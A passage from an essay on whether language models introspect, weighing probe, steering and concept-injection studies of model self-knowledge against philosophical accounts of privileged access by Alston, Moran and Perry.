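
Even the "self-probe" is outside the model. Ashuach and colleagues trained it on correct and incorrect answers, and the model never receives the probe's output. The gap therefore shows that a model's hidden states contain some private information about what it can answer, but not that the model uses this information. They call their analysis correlational and suggest steering along the direction the probe found.

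Other experiments test whether a model can report on itself more accurately than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two of them. In one, a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In the other, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

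*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports another advantage of having access to the model. The researchers added an observer to an existing assistant and trained it to answer checkable questions about the assistant's behavior. The observer outperformed external models trained on the same data. But because the researchers trained it only on visible behavior, they leave open whether it can report internal states that don't affect the assistant's outputs.

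### A private signal that the model doesn't report

In one recent study, an outside measurement picked up more of a model's private information than the model's own reports did. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, studied 33 models that take both images and text. Before a model answered any test questions, they asked it to predict its accuracy on types of task such as counting objects or reading charts.

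The open models predicted their own weaknesses poorly. Given two kinds of task, their predictions identified the one they were worse at in 52% of cases, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94%. Most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them, so even a good prediction could have come from general knowledge of which tasks are hard.

To isolate knowledge of the model itself, Kim and Moon removed the shared difficulty. For each kind of task a, let R be the other models' average accuracy, y the model's actual accuracy and p its prediction. They fitted two straight lines:

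y(a) = α + βR(a) + e(a)

p(a) = α′ + β′R(a) + d(a)

The remainder e shows where the model does better or worse than expected from the other models' results, and d shows where its prediction is unusually high or low. If a model knows its own particular strengths, e and d should be correlated. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash did 8 points better than expected at finding small objects in large images, but its prediction for that task was 4 points lower than expected.

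| Measure | Average correlation with the model's particular strengths |
|---|---|
| Its own predictions before solving | +0.12 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | −0.01 |
| Its stated confidence after each answer | +0.13 |
| The probability it gave its own answers, five questions per task | +0.26 |
| The probability other models gave their answers to the same questions | −0.01 |

The models' own predictions were slightly better than other models' predictions, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out zero. Three models trained on their own past accuracy learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but they predicted their particular weaknesses no better than when they were trained on another model's results. Probes on the same three models' hidden states before they solved the tasks also found no private information about these weaknesses, but the probes could easily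 have missed it because they had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from at a time.

The information did appear once a model began to answer, because the probabilities it assigned to its own words reflected its particular strengths. Other models' probabilities did not reflect those strengths, so a peer model lacks this information, but anyone who can see the model's probabilities has it, including users of commercial services that return them. The model's own statements conveyed only about half as much. If privileged access means that a model can find out something about itself better than others can, the outsiders who could see the probabilities had the advantage here.

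### Would a brain scanner make a thought any less one's own?

A probe that reads the model's internal states can in principle match any report the model makes. Defining introspection as requiring an advantage over every possible observer would therefore rule it out in models, and might rule out human introspection too. If a brain scanner could read a woman's thoughts as they occurred, more accurately than she could report them, they would still be her thoughts even though they were no longer secret.

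One explanation is that a thought belongs to her because of its role in her mind. When she thinks that she has left the stove on, the thought worries her and, together with her other beliefs, makes her go home. The scanner's record of the thought has no such effects unless someone reads it and acts on it. Similarly, a familiarity signal in Gemma helps determine Gemma's reply, while a probe's reading of that signal changes nothing in the model. A probe's ability to read the signal is therefore no reason to deny that the signal is Gemma's own.

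This argument shows that a state can remain a person's own when others can read it, but it doesn't explain what makes her aware of that state or establish that Gemma is aware of anything. A woman's blood pressure is also hers and affects her body in many ways, but she usually needs a cuff to find out what it is. The argument is more persuasive with thoughts because we already assume that she is aware of them.

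Comsa and Shanahan quote a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish that might fill this gap without requiring secrecy. By this definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behavior as it acts. The steering experiments give evidence about whether the signal controls behavior, but not about whether it represents a state of the model.

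An outside probe can also become part of the model. Suppose an engineer trained a probe on Bielik, the Polish model that almost never refuses, and fed the probe's output back into the model's later layers, which learned to use it. The probe would then serve the same function as Gemma's own familiarity signal, and it would be odd to deny that it was part of the system just because somebody added it later.

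Song and colleagues can partly resist the scanner argument, because they compare the model only with outsiders who use no more computation than it does, so a scanner that used more wouldn't deprive anyone of introspection. But a simple probe uses far less. For Gemma-4-12B, whose hidden state has 3,840 entries, a probe takes about that many multiplications, compared with billions to run the model on a single token. An observer who must also run the model can stop at the layer where the signal appears, while the model needs all of its layers to produce a report.

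Training the probe takes many labeled examples, and Song and colleagues exclude outsiders with "special knowledge of the situation", so they might reject a probe built for this particular model. But if such probes became widely available, a model could stop counting as introspecting under their definition without any change in how it works. That consequence is easier to accept if the definition is about usefulness, since self-reports are most useful when they save us from checking the model another way. A readily available probe would make self-reports less useful, but it wouldn't settle whether the state is the model's own.

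### What Alston's distinctions leave standing

"Privileged access" can mean several things, and some of them ask for far more than a familiarity signal could provide. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, separates the claims that philosophers have made about people's knowledge of their own mental states:

| Kind of privilege | What it would guarantee a person |
|---|---|
| Infallibility | None of her beliefs about her current mental states could be mistaken |
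| Omniscience | She would know about every such state |
| Indubitability | Nobody could have grounds for doubting her beliefs about them |
| Incorrigibility | Nobody else could show that one of these beliefs was mistaken |
| Self-warrant | She would be justified in every such belief |
| Truth-sufficiency | She would be justified in every such belief that was true |

Each claim also says that nobody else has the same privilege.

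Models clearly lack the first four with respect to their stored knowledge, since researchers can compare models' judgments about what they know with their answers and find both false claims to know and false denials. Models also seem to lack self-warrant, since a few irrelevant words before a question can sharply lower their confidence. They seem to lack truth-sufficiency too, because a judgment that depends on irrelevant words can be right by accident.

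But people don't have all of these privileges either. Alston describes an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter at home because she fears the girl will become a rival, but sincerely believes she only wants to protect her. She is wrong about her own desires, and other people may be able to tell. Such cases are a strong reason to deny that people are infallible or omniscient about their beliefs and desires. A stored fact is more like a belief than a pain.

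Immediacy is a more promising candidate. In one of the two senses Alston distinguishes, knowledge is causally immediate if nothing comes between the state and the belief about it. Alston set this sense aside because hardly anything was known about how people form beliefs about their own minds. Researchers can trace some of this process in a language model, and they find intermediate steps, such as the features that suppress Claude's default refusal.

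Knowledge is immediate in the second, epistemic sense if its justification doesn't rest on other knowledge. If a man learns that his brother dislikes his job by hearing him complain about it, his knowledge rests on the complaint. When he knows that he feels disturbed, he doesn't seem to rely on any other knowledge. Immediate knowledge can still need a justification. On some views of perception, seeing a fire justifies us in believing that it is there because our senses are working normally, not because we have reasoned from some other fact.

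A model's judgment that it doesn't know a name could be immediate in this way, unlike its temperature reports, which depend on the sentence it has just written. If the judgment came straight from a reliable familiarity signal, the model would need no such evidence, while a researcher using a probe would have to know both the reading and that the probe was reliable. The model and the researcher would then know the same thing in different ways, even if the researcher were right more often. This asymmetry wouldn't depend on secrecy. But it would require the model to form a judgment, and the signal might lead to a refusal without one.

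Ownership also does not require that only one person have immediate knowledge of a state. If surgeons connected two people's brains so that one directly knew what the other was thinking, the thoughts would still belong to the person thinking them, even though Alston's condition that nobody else has the privilege would not be met.

### Moran on making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran offers a different account of why a person has special authority over her own beliefs. He argues that it comes mainly from her responsibility for what she believes, not from a better view of her own mind. If someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather. In deciding that it will rain, she also settles what she believes.

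Moran contrasts this with a person in therapy who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her. She may be right that she believes this, but when she considers what her brother did, she finds no reason to think he betrayed her. She can report the belief as a fact about herself, much as the analyst could, but she can't endorse it as her own view.

On this account, a scanner that predicted a woman's beliefs perfectly would not take over her authority, because it couldn't make up her mind for her. Being the only one who knows about a belief is also not enough for authority, since the patient would still be estranged from her hidden belief even if nobody else knew about it.

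Moran's account applies only in part to a familiarity signal. A model can't weigh reasons to settle whether it has stored a birth year, just as a person can't decide to remember a date, so the account gives neither of them special authority about what is in memory. It fits better with the decision to assert or withhold an answer. When a model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, "I don't know" could express that it has considered the question and come to no view.

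If it did, the model should act consistently with that position afterward. It shouldn't name a sport a moment later without a new reason, and it should give an answer if a trustworthy document supplies one. Researchers could test this by telling a model in the prompt that a probe has found a player's name to be unfamiliar to it. If the model replied that it didn't know the player but then confidently invented a birth date when asked, it would be repeating the researchers' finding about itself, as the patient repeats her analyst's, without withholding judgment about the player.

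## Whether the signal is about the model or about the world

A familiarity signal can belong to the model and affect its answers while being about the names in its input, just as a person's memory of a stranger's face is her own but is about the stranger. If the signal marks LeBron James as familiar, it could mean "this person is well known", which is about the world, or "I can recall facts about this person", which is about the model. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the second reading, describing Gemma 2 as detecting whether it can recall facts about an entity.

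### Fame and the model's own knowledge

Two kinds of people could separate these readings: famous people who are missing from a model's training text, and obscure people about whom the model has learned a lot. Polish celebrities come close to the first kind for models that have read little Polish. Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and measured their popularity by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. A probe then scored how familiar each name was to each of twelve models. Brzezinka also checked sampled answers about some of the names:

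| Model | Correlation of familiarity score with popularity | Correct answers, most popular tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 68% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 43% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 16% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 | 25%, excluding refusals |

The signal depends on what a model was trained on. The score follows Polish singers' fame much more closely in the models with extra training on Polish, even though the singers' fame is the same whichever model is tested. Such training also raised the correlation between score and fame in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.19 to 0.36.

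This supports the self reading less than it seems to. A model can learn who is famous only from its training text, so a signal about fame would also work badly in a model that had read little Polish. On both readings, we would expect the signal to mark a star as unfamiliar if the model had never read about her, and the readings differ only on whether that would be a mistake.

The familiarity score also helped predict errors by Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after Brzezinka accounted for popularity and the type of name. It therefore carries some information about these models' knowledge that page views don't. But page views over one year are a rough measure of fame, because a dead poet whom every Polish pupil studies may get fewer views than a new pop star.

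How a model's knowledge varies with an entity's popularity also differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three popularity groups by how many statements the Wikidata database has about them. GPT-5.4's recall, roughly the share of the facts it could produce, rose from 0.34 in the least popular group to 0.47 in the most popular, while the share of its claims that were correct fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both figures rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed around 0.09 in all three groups.

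Researchers could test whether the signal tracks a person's fame or the model's own knowledge by training a model on people for whom the two differ. They might teach it fifty facts about a village clerk, in text that repeatedly states that nobody outside the village has heard of her, and teach it only that a certain cellist is world-famous. Both names should appear equally often. The signal should then be stronger for the cellist if it tracks fame, and stronger for the clerk if it tracks the model's own knowledge.

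If the signal were equally strong for both, it might mean roughly that the model has often read the name. That would be a fact about the model, but about its history rather than what it can recall. The smallest Bielik model in Brzezinka's tests fits this description, since it recognised famous athletes but described none of them fully correctly.

### What the refusal examples rewarded

On Dretske's account, what a signal represents depends on what it indicated when training connected it to the behavior. It therefore matters how developers chose the questions they trained a model to refuse.

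Suppose the developers have 50 questions about famous people, of which the model can answer 40, and 50 about obscure people, of which it can answer 10. If they train it to refuse the questions it can't answer, a signal of its own knowledge would give the right response on all 100, and a signal of fame would do so on 80. If they train it to refuse all questions about obscure people, the fame signal would be right on all 100 and the knowledge signal on 80. In both cases, only the 20 questions on which fame and knowledge disagree favor one signal over the other.

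*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used Llama 3's own wrong answers to decide which questions to train it to refuse. The developers took passages from the model's original training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3, then had it judge, with the passage as a reference, whether the answers were correct and informative. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which the developers then trained it on.

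Since the questions came from the training data, the model had been trained on the passages that answered them. The refusals therefore mark facts that it was trained on but couldn't produce, which could include facts about famous people. If a signal came to control refusal because it indicated such failures, its function would be to track something about the model.

There are two reasons for doubt. The description refers only to "Llama 3", so the 8-billion-parameter model that researchers later steered may have learned from a larger version's failures. The model may also lack a good signal of the failures for training to use. Cheang and colleagues found, for example, that Llama 3 8B hardly learned to refuse when its wrong answers depended heavily on the name.

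Much less is public about Gemma 2. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that, as with its earlier Gemini models, Google included data that encourages refusals and hedging, and that this improved factuality. The paper doesn't explain how Google chose the examples. A larger "teacher" model wrote most of the responses for the first stage of chat training. If it also wrote the refusals, they may reflect what the teacher didn't know, or what it treated as obscure. But Google also used the teacher to correct the kind of text Gemma produces, so training could have responded to Gemma's own mistakes.

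The case for a function that concerns the model is therefore better documented for Llama, although most of the steering experiments used Gemma.

The latents in Gemma 2 may also have had a function before chat training. They affect how strongly the model attends to a name while retrieving facts. A signal for that purpose should track whether the model has facts to retrieve, not whether the person is famous. But a signal of fame also helps a model predict text, because articles about stars differ from articles about amateurs. The original training could have shaped the latents for either purpose or both.

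### Whether self-knowledge needs an "I"

Even a signal whose function concerns the model might not represent the model as itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter, and Perry eventually realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch.

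Perry had believed all along, truly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, but he kept pushing his cart along the trail from the sack. Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Perry explains the change by saying he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a description or a name loses the explanation. If Perry had forgotten his own name, for example, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking.

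The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* uses the analogy of someone who can draw a map of the world but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow. The entry adds that Perry's problem was not knowing which shopper he was, rather than where he was or what time it was.

Similarly, a model might represent that Gemma 2 2B has no facts about Leo Barnhorst and still invent a birthplace for him, if nothing connected that information to its own answer. This suggests that self-knowledge requires something that plays the role of "I".

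But a signal may not need a symbol for its owner if only its owner uses it. A car's fuel gauge needs no label identifying the car, because it is wired to that car's tank and read by that car's driver. If a depot displayed the gauges of fifty cars on one wall, each would need a label. Perry (2022), *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, uses "self-informative" roughly to describe ways of getting information that is normally about oneself, and "self-effecting" to describe ways of acting that normally affect oneself. A familiarity signal could fit both descriptions, since it comes from the model's processing of a name and affects the same model's reply.

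I think this reply rebuts the demand for an explicit "I", but it makes it very easy for a signal to count as being about oneself. The fuel gauge counts because it concerns its own car, yet the car knows nothing. A chat model also gets questions about what its user, the public or another model knows, so, like the depot, it needs some way to keep information about itself separate from information about others. The "I" in "I don't have access to that information" doesn't show that the model can do this, because it could have learned the whole phrase from training examples.

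### Reporting an injected concept

Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness ask for more than a fuel gauge provides. They apply to a model's description of its own internal state:

1. Accuracy: the description must be true.
2. Grounding: it must depend causally on the state. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase fails this criterion.
3. Internality: the influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it is obsessed with a topic by rereading what it wrote fails this one.
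4. Metacognitive representation: the model must register internally that it is in the state before or while it describes it.

Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with an example. Researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with the usual "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because the stimulation has made that word the most likely one. The report is correct, but the model may not have recognised anything about its own state until it finished the sentence.

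To test models against these criteria, Lindsey injected concepts by adding vectors to the models' hidden states. The vector for a word was the hidden state after a request to "Tell me about" that word, minus the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vector was added from just before that question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as successful if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and identified the concept correctly.

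Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 words, at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models reported an injected thought. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes. When the prompt only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

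An impulse to say "ocean" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, so these successes seem to require a further step. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but says the experiments don't demonstrate one directly. The "yes" might come from a mechanism that responds to activity that doesn't fit the context, and the injected vector could then supply the word.

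Another of Lindsey's experiments involves a state that is more clearly about the model. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident, but did so less often when Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the forced answer. Injecting the vector afterward had no such effect. The model's judgment apparently depends partly on earlier hidden states that indicate what it was about to say.

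### Whether something changed, and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) examined how a change in the hidden state leads to a report. Each prompt contained ten labeled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or made no change, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text was the same either way, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue.

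| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also raised many false alarms. With one set of shuffled labels, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

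Random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below chance. This is evidence against a simple mechanism like the hypothetical program Singh and colleagues describe, which reports tampering whenever its internal state gets too large.

Zou and colleagues then found that in each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers ("gate heads") affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two in a later layer ("router heads") help select the position. The researchers set the gate heads to their values from an injection at one word and the router heads to their values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' word 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal values, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried the position.

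The report is therefore more than a direct translation of the injected concept into words. But a gate isn't necessarily a representation of the model's own state. Claude's "can't answer" features also suppress an answer that other features support, and they could do so without representing that Claude doesn't know the answer.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

A model can also learn to describe its internal state correctly without using that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. In work from October 2026, they trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active one of its neurons had been at a particular token. They also trained it to report attention weights, and trained Gemma 2 2B to report whether a sparse autoencoder latent was active.

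After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. The researchers then replaced the real value with another while the model ran. A report that depended on the neuron should have followed the replacement. Reports on some neurons in early layers did, with a correlation of up to 0.86. For signals in late layers, the reports were at chance level unless the token came at the end of the text. The text that determines a neuron's activity also affects the rest of the network, so the model could estimate the activity from other hidden states.

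To prevent this, Tang and colleagues included replaced values in the training. They minimised

L = w · L(natural) + (1 − w) · L(replaced) + β · L(drift)

where the first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and replaced values, and the third penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Reports of replaced values improved greatly, mostly in the middle layers, and reports of natural values stayed about as accurate. The advantage was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

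Tang and colleagues set aside Lindsey's fourth criterion and acknowledge that one could call their trained reporter a probe. Their result still matters for self-reports about knowledge, because a chat model could learn when to say "I don't know this player" from the look of a name or the wording of a question. Those reports could be mostly right without depending on the familiarity signal. Steering the entity latents slightly changed Gemma 2's self-reports, so they depend at least partly on the signal.

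A model's judgment about what it knows can also bypass the facts it has stored. If developers train a model to judge which questions it can answer, it may instead learn which questions are easy. Fu and colleagues train the judgment on several saved copies of a model, which partly guards against this in the same way that interventional training does.

### Applying the criteria to "I don't know this player"

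How well a refusal meets Lindsey's criteria depends on what we think it describes. If "I don't know this player" means only that the name is unfamiliar to the model, the steering results are evidence of grounding, because changing familiarity changes the reply. If it means that the model has no facts about the player, grounding requires the reply to change when the model gains or loses those facts. Nobody seems to have shown this for the entity latents, and models' judgments about what they know often lag behind newly learned facts.

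Internality is the easiest criterion to meet because the signal forms before the model has written any text from which it could infer its ignorance. Accuracy varies by model and by type of name.

The evidence is weakest for a metacognitive representation. An apology could be unfamiliarity translated directly into words, like "love" in Lindsey's example. Claude's apology may require even less, since Claude refuses by default.

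A ten-position version of the task could test both this criterion and the two readings. Researchers would list ten people whom a model knows about equally well, with invented popularity figures before the names. They would raise the unknown-entity latent at one name, within its natural range, and ask the model which person it knows least about. In separate runs, they would ask which person is least famous and which one a different model would be least likely to know. If raising the latent made the model choose that name only when asked about its own knowledge, that would be good evidence that the model treats the signal as information about itself. If it made the model choose that name for all three questions, the signal would look more like a general mark of obscurity.
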